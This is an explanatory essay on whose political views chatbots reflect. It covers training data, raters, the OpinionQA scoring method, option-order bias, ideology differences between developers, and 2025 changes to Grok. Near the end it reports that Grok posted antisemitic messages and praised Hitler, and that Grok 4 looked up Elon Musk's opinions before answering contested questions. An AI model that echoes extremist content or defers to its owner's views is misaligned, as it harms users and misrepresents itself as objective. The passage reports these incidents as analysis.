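# Whose views chatbots express, and why one chatbot cannot stand in for public opinion

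## How a chatbot's answers are formed and how public opinion is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces and picking one at random according to those probabilities. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation. People ask chatbots about contested issues, such as how many immigrants to admit, what to tax, and whether to keep the death penalty. The answers often lean one way, and researchers have spent several years working out whose views they resemble. Some companies now ask AI what the public thinks instead of surveying people, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling (2026).

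Talk of a chatbot's "views" is shorthand. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) state in a footnote to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that they do not think language models have opinions of their own; the answers reflect the opinions of the people involved in making the models. A great many people are involved, at different stages.

### Where views enter a chatbot

Developers first collect a huge body of text, mostly from the web, filter it, and adjust a program until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

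Most commercial developers do not publish their training text, so Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of open models. They used a pair of language models to sort random samples of documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of documents in the large general collections had a detectable leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. The sorting missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true ratios may be higher. Four collections with quite different curation leaned the same way as one another on each of the eight policy issues checked, so filtering seems to matter less than one might expect.

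Ceron and colleagues then put 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools to the models. Across the eight issues, the stances in a model's training text and in its answers correlated at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. That correlation is high, but it is based on only eight issues. The training collections are also so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match another developer's collection about as well as its own. The researchers call the link an association, and their data cannot show how much the answers would change if a developer changed the text.

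Human-feedback training comes next and involves a much smaller set of people. Raters read several answers to the same request and rank them. The developer trains a second program, a reward model, to predict the rankings, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Under the usual formula, if two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. An answer with a two-point lead has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so where raters split along political or religious lines, that score reflects something like an average of their preferences.

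*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes its raters in unusual detail. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well their judgments agreed with those of its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI sent most comparisons to only one rater, which left much of the remaining disagreement out of the data. The ratings also reflected the researchers' guidance as well as the contractors' own tastes. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and told the contractors during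 training to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, though they reversed that order for the final evaluation. Rater pools also differ between projects. The raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American.

Who rates a chatbot's answers matters, though perhaps less than what the developer does with the ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany judge a model's answers to prompts about gender. People who saw the same answer gave it different ratings about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models trained on different groups' ratings differed by a few percentage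 points on these measures. How the ratings were combined had a larger effect, since keeping every rating cut toxicity by roughly 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. Members of the same group also often disagreed with each other, so there was no single set of women's or conservatives' preferences for a model to learn.

A chatbot's leaning may not follow from a profile of its raters, such as young graduates. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven publicly available reward models to score the answer options of 493 American survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups in a fairly similar order, and the best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. These reward models had different raters from OpenAI's 40 contractors,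 so the two findings do not conflict. Together they suggest that a system's leaning has to be measured.

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. Defaults in the first version, listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Even these neutral-sounding defaults require someone to decide which questions are open and which facts are settled. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that what "helpful and safe" means is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". Dozens of employees have contributed text, and the company takes public feedback. According to the same document, models depart from the rules because training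 lags behind revisions and cannot cover every situation, and because a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

A chatbot's model usually receives more than the user's words. The company running the service can send it hidden instructions, which developers call system messages, before the conversation begins. These can set the tone, the topics or even the point of view. OpenAI promises never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover other businesses that build chatbots on OpenAI's models, and they may steer the point of view within safety limits. Two products built on the same model can therefore answer the same political question differently.

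The last influence on an answer is the user's own wording. OpenAI's rules let a user override the default of objectivity by explicitly asking for a one-sided case. Smaller details can also affect the answer, such as the phrasing of a question, the order of the options, or a hint about what the asker believes. To average out the effects of phrasing and chance, Ceron and colleagues gave a model 72 versions of each statement, 30 times each, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A person who asks a question once sees only one of the answers the model might give.

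### Sociotechnical bias

Sociotechnical bias arises from people, institutions and technology together, so no single component need be at fault. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds on this idea and distinguishes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary procedures of institutions, statistical bias from unrepresentative data or unsuitable calculations, and human bias from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use a system. Systemic and statistical bias can both occur without prejudice, and human biases are mostly unconscious.

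In OpenAI's 2022 project, a series of sensible choices each narrowed the range of people whose preferences shaped the model, though nobody needed to want a particular political result. Using a small team of contractors made communication easier, and screening them for agreement with the researchers made the ratings more consistent. The requests used in the rating work came largely from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Replacing one biased rater would have changed very little. The developer is still responsible for the outcome because it made the choices, but an auditor who looks for a fault in the data or the code alone may well find none.

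Schwartz and colleagues also give the statistical meaning of bias, a systematic distortion that makes a result unrepresentative, as opposed to random error, which balances out on average. Calling a result unrepresentative requires a population to compare it with, and for public opinion, surveys provide that comparison.

### What a survey measures

A survey starts with a population, the people its results are meant to describe. For a survey of June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) defines it as adults living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons. Pew cannot question all of them, so it draws a sample. It picks home addresses at random from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to each household, and asks the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. Pew invited 4,069 panel members to take the June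 survey, and 3,488 did.

Random selection lets a pollster calculate a margin of error. Pew puts it at plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for the full sample, at the 95% level. This means that if Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within 1.8 points of the figure the same method would give without chance differences in who was selected. Smaller groups have wider margins, at 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats (counting people who lean to either party). If the two samples are treated as independent, the margin for the gap between the parties is wider still, at $\sqrt{2.8^2+2.6^2}$, or about 3.8 points, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. None of these margins covers errors from a badly worded question.

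The people who answer a survey never mirror the population exactly, so pollsters correct for this with weights. Suppose 1,000 adults in a city answer the question "Should the city charge drivers a fee to enter the centre at rush hour?" Only 100 of them are under 30, although under-30s make up 20% of the city's adults. Support for the fee is 60% among under-30s and 35% among everyone else. A plain count gives 37.5% support. Counting each younger person twice and each older person about 0.89 times restores the true proportions and gives 40%. If another 50% oppose the fee and 10% are unsure, those three shares are the survey's opinion distribution. The 25-point gap between the age groups is as much a part of the finding as the total. Pew weights by many more characteristics, including education, race, religion, party, internet use and how people voted in 2024.

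Weights correct only for the characteristics the pollster includes in them, so non-response remains a problem. In the June survey, 86% of the invited panel members answered, but that figure leaves out everyone lost earlier. About 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those Pew then invited joined the panel, and 40% of those were still active by June. Multiplying all four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a second survey with the same cumulative rate. A low rate does not in itself make a survey wrong, but the result will be off if the people who stay away think differently from participants of the same age, education, party and so on, and the pollster often has no way to check.

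Following up with people who do not respond is expensive. Pew Research Center pays each respondent $5 to $20, depending on how hard their group is to reach, sends postcards and reminders, and has interviewers call telephone respondents up to six times. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an essay on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, the machine learning researcher Ambuj Tewari cites a price in the tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Opt-in polls, which anyone can join online, cost less. Pew acknowledges that they can give similar results for adults as a whole, but they have produced erroneous figures for young adults and for rare behaviours, partly because some people hurry through for the reward and tend to answer "yes" or "approve" whatever the question. Language models are appealing because they can return 1,000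 answers almost at once for very little money.

### Three uses of a model

People who say they "asked AI" about public opinion may have done any of three things, and the congestion fee example shows how much these differ. The model's figures in this example are also invented.

Someone might ask a chatbot the question with no further context and take its default answer as typical of people. The chatbot would probably list arguments on both sides. If pressed to choose, it might pick "support" 96 times in 100. That figure measures how consistently the chatbot gives the same answer, not what the residents of any city think. Researchers do compare default answers with survey results, and they call the closeness of the match representativeness, but they need the survey first.

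A second approach, called silicon sampling, is to have the model play many people. A researcher writes 1,000 descriptions in proportion to the city's census, such as a 63-year-old retired nurse who drives or a 24-year-old student who cycles, has the model answer as each person, and counts the results. This gives a full distribution with a breakdown by group, so it looks much like a poll. Suppose 85% of the simulated under-30s support the fee and 35% of the rest do. Total support is then 45%, only five points from the survey, but the figure for under-30s is off by 25 points. Adding another 9,000 simulated residents would make these numbers more stable but no more accurate, so a margin of error calculated from the number of simulated answers would mean little.

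In the third use, the researcher asks the model to forecast what share of residents will say "support" when a pollster calls, and the model returns a single estimate, perhaps 41%. That would be a good forecast, and it could come from polls in the training text about similar fees elsewhere. The forecast's accuracy would not show whether the model can play a 24-year-old cyclist convincingly or whether its default answer leans left or right. Forecasting a referendum on the fee would be harder, because the model would also have to estimate who will vote.

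## Nine language models compared with 60 groups of Americans

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built a question set and a scoring method for comparing a model's default answers with public opinion. Later studies, including Elle's work on reward models, used both. The question set, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and abortion to privacy and driverless cars. Because Pew records each respondent's age, religion, income and other details, the researchers could also work out how each of 60 groups had answered, such as Republicans, Hindus or widowed people.

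The researchers put the questions to nine models from two developers, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the other five had been trained further to follow people's wishes better. Such models are usually called "feedback-trained", although some learned only from answers people had written, not ratings. All nine date from before 2023, so the scores below describe models that are long out of date.

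### From letters to a score

The researchers gave the model a question with lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each letter coming next rather than collecting written replies. They scaled these probabilities to add up to 100% and treated the result as the model's opinion distribution. For example, if A, B, C and D had probabilities of 6%, 12%, 18% and 24%, they would become 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the 40% originally assigned to other text would be ignored. The researchers also left out the option to refuse. OpenAI's three larger feedback-trained models gave that option only about 2% to 4%, though a chatbot in conversation may well decline to take sides.

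Most survey options have an order, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and a near miss should cost less than a complete reversal. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance. It treats a distribution as sand piled on numbered positions and measures the least work that would reshape one pile into another, where work is the share moved times the number of steps it travels. With $N$ options the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score for one question is

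$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

The average over all questions falls between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose 10% of people choose option 1, 20% option 2, 30% option 3 and 40% option 4, while a model always chooses option 4, the most popular answer. To match the model's distribution, 10% of people would have to move three steps, 20% two steps and 30% one step, so the distance is $0.1\times3+0.2\times2+0.3\times1=1.0$. The score is $1-1.0/3$, or 0.67.

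Another model spreads its answers evenly, with 25% on each option. A quick way to get the distance here is to add up the gaps between running totals. After options 1, 2 and 3 the people's totals are 10%, 30% and 60%, and the model's are 25%, 50% and 75%. The distance is $0.15+0.20+0.15=0.5$, and the score is $1-0.5/3$, or 0.83. The same arithmetic gives scores for a few other models:

| Model's answers (options 1 / 2 / 3 / 4) | Distance | Score |
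|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The even spread scores higher than always giving the most popular answer, even though it contains no information about what people think. Always giving option 3 also scores higher, because option 3 is nearer the middle. A model with the public's views exactly reversed (40/30/20/10) scores 0.67, the same as a model that always picks the public's favourite. So a low score can mean that a model leans the wrong way or that it leans the right way with too little variety. A score of 0.8 is also less impressive than it sounds if an even spread would have scored 0.83.

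### Why one distribution cannot match everybody

If the people in this example are only half the country, and the other half splits 40/30/20/10, the country as a whole splits evenly, with 25% on each option. A model that matches the country perfectly scores 1.0 against the public and 0.83 against each half. A model that matches one half perfectly scores 1.0 against that half and 0.67 against the other. Both models average 0.83 across the two halves, which is the highest average any model can reach.

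This follows from a property that the Wasserstein distance shares with distances on a map: a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from one group to another cannot exceed the distance from the first group to the model plus the distance from the model to the second. Put in terms of scores, for a model $M$ and groups $G_1$ and $G_2$,

$$A(M,G_1)+A(M,G_2)\le 1+A(G_1,G_2)$$

The more two groups disagree, the less closely a single set of answers can match both. Better training cannot remove this limit. A developer can only choose how to balance the groups, and matching the national distribution is one such choice. Santurkar and colleagues therefore offer their scores as a way to examine models and warn developers against simply maximising them. A perfect match with some groups would also reproduce racist views.

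### What the nine models' answers matched

All 60 groups were closer to the general public in their views than any of the models was. Each group's members are part of the public, which brings the group closer to it, but only slightly for a small group such as Mormons. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

The scores for individual groups show one pattern across groups and another across models. Ada and davinci are OpenAI base models, j1-grande-v2-beta is AI21's feedback-trained model, and text-davinci-003 was OpenAI's newest feedback-trained model in the study.

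| Group | ada | davinci | j1-grande-v2-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.804 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.813 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.790 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.812 | 0.684 |
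| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.789 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.698 |

Within each column, the base models are closest to moderates, people with low incomes and people with little schooling. Text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals, people with high incomes and people with postgraduate degrees. AI21's feedback-trained model kept the base models' pattern, so further training does not always move a model towards liberals.

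Every group in the table, though, is closer to ada than to text-davinci-003, including liberals (0.798 against 0.721). Ada was one of the smallest models in the study. Text-davinci-003 matched liberals somewhat less poorly than it matched other groups, which is much weaker than showing that it represented their views.

Much of the reason is probably that text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer to most questions. For example, it approved of Joe Biden's performance as president with over 99% probability, and no large group of people is that unanimous. To see whose views these single answers matched, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's distribution on contentious topics, moving nearly all of it onto the group's most popular answer. Text-davinci-003's answers resembled the sharpened versions of liberal and moderate opinion. An analyst who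 looked only at top answers would have called it an excellent match for Democrats, but would have missed the disagreement within the group. In the worked example, always giving a group's most popular answer scores just 0.67 when the group splits 10/20/30/40.

The researchers also single out people over 65, widowed people and Mormons as groups that all the models matched poorly. The gaps are small in absolute terms. Ada scored 0.800 with over-65s and 0.828 with under-30s, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700.

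Telling the models which group to imitate moved most of them slightly closer to that group's views, but the gaps between groups remained. For 22 groups and 500 especially divisive questions, the researchers identified the group through an earlier survey answer, a short self-description or an instruction to pretend to be a member. They then kept whichever version worked best on each question. That choice required survey results, so the test favored the models. With persona prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives.

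The models' leanings also varied a good deal by topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were closest to liberals on average, were closest to conservatives on religion. The researchers counted how often the group a model matched best on a topic was also the group it matched best overall. Across 23 topics and a dozen ways of grouping people, such as by income or religion, this was true 62% of the time for the most consistent model and 39% for the least consistent. Calling one of these models "liberal" or "working-class" therefore leaves out a lot, though people also hold mixtures of views.

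### The raters as an explanation

The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of educated liberals. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that this fits the raters surveyed for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who were mostly young graduates, and none was 65 or older. But the researchers warn in a footnote that the resemblance does not show that their method recovers the raters' opinions, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or raters used for its commercial models.

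The paper's own table gives a further reason to doubt that the lack of older raters shaped the model. If it had, one would expect feedback training to widen the gap between young and old, but the gap is 0.025 for the base model davinci and 0.002 for text-davinci-003. This comparison is rough because davinci is not text-davinci-003's direct parent. It is also unclear how the views of raters from the Philippines or Bangladesh would correspond to those of American political groups.

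A slant in a small part of the training examples might be enough to produce a leaning, whoever the raters were. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers favoured free markets and another leaned left. Both used dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The model's answers then moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The model was trained on written examples, not ratings, so the result doesn't directly explain text-davinci-003's leaning. But the experiment shows that a narrow set of examples can change answers on unrelated topics, whereas the comparison with OpenAI's raters rests on a resemblance.

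### Option order and even answers

A more basic objection is that the letter probabilities may not reflect opinions at all. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions about topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The questions came from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and the researchers compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

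All the models favoured whichever option was labelled A, and the smaller models had a stronger preference for it. The researchers suspected this was because "A" often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to favouring "I". With this bias, reversing the order of "male" and "female" on the form can change which population a model seems to represent.

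To cancel the bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and averaged the results. After averaging, a model that always picks A appears to choose every option equally often. The base models' answers were spread almost evenly on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question but still did not closely match the census. Even GPT-4, the best of them, was closer to an even spread than to the real population on 19 of the 25 questions.

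A model that spreads its answers evenly will always appear to represent whichever group is most divided. Such a model scores 1.0 with a group that splits 25/25/25/25, 0.83 with one that splits 10/20/30/40, and 0.53 with one that splits 0/0/10/90. The ranking reflects how divided the groups are and would be the same for any model that ignored the questions. The researchers found this relationship in the Pew questions. Within their demographic categories, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics have answers closest to an even spread, and they are also the groups that the base models had seemed to represent. People over 65 and widowed people have answers furthest from an even spread.

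The objection seriously weakens the findings about base models. Santurkar and colleagues had suggested that base models resemble one another because they learned from similar pools of internet writers. That explanation is unnecessary if the models were mostly giving even answers. The poor match with older and widowed people is probably also due more to agreement within those groups than to who is missing from the training text. Elle's ranking of groups by reward model may have the same problem. She turned reward scores into percentages, which are nearly even when the scores are close, and people with incomes under $30,000 again ranked among the best matched.

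The liberal leaning of OpenAI's feedback-trained models holds up better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it could be an artefact of option order, but they could not afford to test this by running OpenAI's models on the Pew questions. Santurkar and colleagues had run a simpler check by shuffling the options of each question once and repeating the whole analysis. Text-davinci-003 then scored 0.708 with liberals and 0.639 with very conservative people, a slightly wider gap than before. One shuffle cannot remove the bias from any single question, but over 1,498 questions a preference for the letter A has no obvious way of favouring liberals. Near-even answers also cannot explain the leaning of a model that puts 99% of its probability on one option. The finding that none of the models matched the American public is unaffected, since an even spread that ignores the question is not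 a match either.

### Newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of this work on newer models, usually with a few dozen Pew questions. A 2026 replication, discussed under "How answers change with the person asking", found the left lean again in six newer models. The biggest change since 2023 is in how researchers get a distribution of answers from a model.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested the original method by telling models to simulate a biased coin and how often it should land heads. The probabilities the models gave for the next letter, H or T, were badly off. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or simply stated the percentages. The same happened with opinions. The researchers asked models to answer as members of various groups and measured the share of answers that would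 have to change to match the real group. For GPT-4, the error was 55% when they read the letter probabilities and 23% when the model wrote down percentages. Spreading the answers evenly would have given an error of 36%, so letter probabilities made GPT-4 look worse than a model with no knowledge of people, even though it could describe their opinions fairly well.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with the Wasserstein score itself in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. On 38 OpinionQA questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 0.725 when they asked it for a single answer five times and counted the results, and 0.917 when they asked it for the whole distribution. The second score shows how well Claude 3.5 could forecast Americans' answers. A user who asks the chatbot for its view gets something much more like the single answers behind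 the first score.

The evidence on persona prompts is mixed. In Kambhatla and colleagues' test, adding a group's identity to the prompt changed the five main models' average score from 0.725 to 0.727 for repeated answers and from 0.835 to 0.834 for stated percentages. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), persona prompts brought a model closer to every group tested except liberals. Liberals may be the exception because the model's default answers were already close to liberal opinion, but the result doesn't establish that.

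*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test for collapse onto single answers with recent models. The researchers used 59 questions on economic issues from one of the 15 Pew surveys in OpinionQA, and three pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version with further training. To avoid any bias towards letters, they left out the answer options and had the models reply in free text as survey participants. Another language model then sorted the replies into Pew's categories. Its sorting agreed only moderately well with a human expert's, but the same sorting method was used for both models in each pair.

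| Model family | Distance from real answers, base model | Distance, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.443 | 0.643 |

These are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. An even spread of answers would have had a distance of 0.582. Two of the three further-trained models did worse than that and the third barely beat it, because their replies were so alike. Raising the randomness of their output did not fix this. The base models beat the even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons. This partly answers Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, since the base models did track opinion to some degree once the lettered options were gone. But on a stricter measure that treats near and far misses alike, they beat the even spread in only 11 of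 the 21.

Further training generally improved the models' forecasts, but it made their simulated respondents worse. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only as a forecaster, had a distance of 0.267, the best result in the study. Outsiders cannot check whether its replies as a respondent would also bunch together more than those of its base model, because developers do not release the base versions of their leading models.

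Asking for percentages does not solve the problem with even answers either. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, scored an Olmo model's stated percentages against survey results from 66 countries and regions, without telling it which country to describe. Mongolia had the second-best score, about level with the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. It scored well because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, and so were the model's percentages.

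Liu and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated percentages agree with the answer it would give. They asked three models to answer as a typical member of each national group. On 37% of the questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it would choose if it had to pick one.

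## Models from different developers on the same political questions

Santurkar and colleagues tested models from only two companies, on American questions, so their results cannot show how much a model's answers depend on who built it or where. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. They collected the answers in late 2024, so the findings are about an older generation of models.

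### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe 3,991 people, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They avoided survey questions because models' answers to them change with the wording and the order of the options. The names came from a database of historical figures built on Wikipedia. All were people born after 1850 who were alive in 1920 or later and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Each model wrote its descriptions in whichever of those languages it supported.

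Nothing in the request suggested that anyone would look for a judgement in the reply. The researchers then opened a new conversation with the same model, pasted in the description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral. The new conversation mattered because models refused much less often when the text seemed to be somebody else's. Because the same model wrote and rated each description, the rating depends on both how the model writes and how it reads. A model that writes evenly but takes any criticism as hostility would get the same scores as a model that writes harshly.

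To connect the ratings of people to political positions, Buyl and colleagues adapted 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to classify party programmes. GPT-4 assigned tags to each person based on their English Wikipedia summary. The researchers converted the five ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a model's score for a tag was its average rating of everyone with that tag. For example, if a model rated three environmentalists neutral, positive and very positive, its environmentalism score would be 0.75.

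The tags are rough. Snowden's tags include support for human rights, criticism of the United States, and a positive stance towards Russia, which gave him citizenship. A favorable description of Snowden therefore raises a model's pro-Russia score, even if the praise is only about privacy. These errors should partly average out over thousands of people.

The researchers treated each model in each language as a separate respondent, so GPT-4o in French and GPT-4o in Russian counted as two. They summarised the respondents' scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the 61 scores that varies most between respondents, then a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first dimension accounted for 54.7% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted it as running from progressive pluralism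 to conservative nationalism. The second accounted for 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power. The two dimensions leave about a third of the variance unexplained.

These percentages show the pattern of the differences, not their size. Co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be "relatively small when considered in isolation", but De Bie expects them to matter because so many people will use the models.

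### Language, region and company

Models writing in English, French or Spanish were relatively favourable towards people tagged with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. In Russian, they were more favourable towards pro-Russian figures and less favourable towards pro-Western ones. In Chinese, they favoured figures sympathetic to the Chinese state and rated its critics very low.

Some of the difference between the Chinese-language and English-language averages may come from which models were in each. All 19 models could write in English, but only nine supported Chinese, and four of those nine were made in China. The Chinese-language average would therefore be closer to the views of Chinese-made models even if the language of the prompt had no effect. Dolan reports that the same model often leaned differently in Chinese and in English, so language probably matters, but comparing the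 averages makes its effect look clearer than it is.

Grouping the models by region gave broadly similar contrasts. The largest gap was between models from Arab countries and all the others, but the Arab group had only two models, Jais with 30 billion parameters and Silma with 9 billion. Most of the American models were many times larger. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven open models in 14 languages, found that larger models consistently gave more libertarian-left answers, so size could explain part of the gap. Size can't explain everything, because Teuken, a German model with only 7 billion parameters, was at the progressive extreme in French and Spanish. Its developers had set out to reflect European values.

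Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese companies' models writing in Chinese with American companies' models writing in English. The American group described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably. The Chinese group described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably, with a few exceptions. This is the study's most striking contrast, but the groups differ in both language and country, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

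China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese developer with different opinions would still have to comply, so its model's answers would reflect the government's views more than those of its creators. The researchers argue that regional differences on top of language differences suggest that design choices affect the answers, not only the text available in each language. That seems right, but choosing the training text is also a design choice, so the argument cannot separate the effect of the text from that of later training. The researchers say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little.

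The comparison among American models in English is cleaner because language and country stay fixed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Many people would have predicted that difference, but it is hard to explain from the five companies' politics why Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok while Meta's resembled Gemini. The researchers picked Gemini and Grok for close comparison because they were the furthest apart, so the claim in the paper's title fits that pair better than it fits American models in general.

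Models from many developers share some political positions. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) translated 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries into English and had nine models respond to them by choosing a label such as "support" or "oppose" and by writing replies. Most of the models supported posts from Ukrainian political groups and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. The results include only posts on which a model's stance stayed reasonably consistent across seven prompts.

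Comparing finished models will probably never settle how much a creator's views matter, because the models differ in too many other ways. Watching one developer change one thing would be more informative. Graham and colleagues made such a change when they trained GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers, and xAI did something similar in public.

### Changes to Grok in 2025

Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to "woke" chatbots. According to a reply Grok gave a user in June 2025, right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of parroting the established media, and said he was working on it.

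In early July xAI changed Grok's hidden instructions, telling it to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The New York Times compared successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues.

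On 8 July Grok also posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed an update to the code around the model, which had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Days later, users noticed the newly released Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what the company or Musk might have said. The company changed the instructions again.

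These episodes are better evidence of a developer's influence than any comparison between countries, because the answers changed within days of the instructions. They also suggest that a developer's control is crude, since Musk got many of the answers he wanted but also a leftward shift on social issues and posts that the company disowned.

### Six models before the Swedish election

A year later, researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology compared a newer version of Grok with five competitors. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had the six models write Swedish texts on the issues in the September 2026 parliamentary election. Nearly all of the 107 issues were policy proposals, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro". Most of the issues came from voting-advice tools, which are online questionnaires that match voters to parties.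 The tools also supplied the eight parliamentary parties' positions on 97 of the issues.

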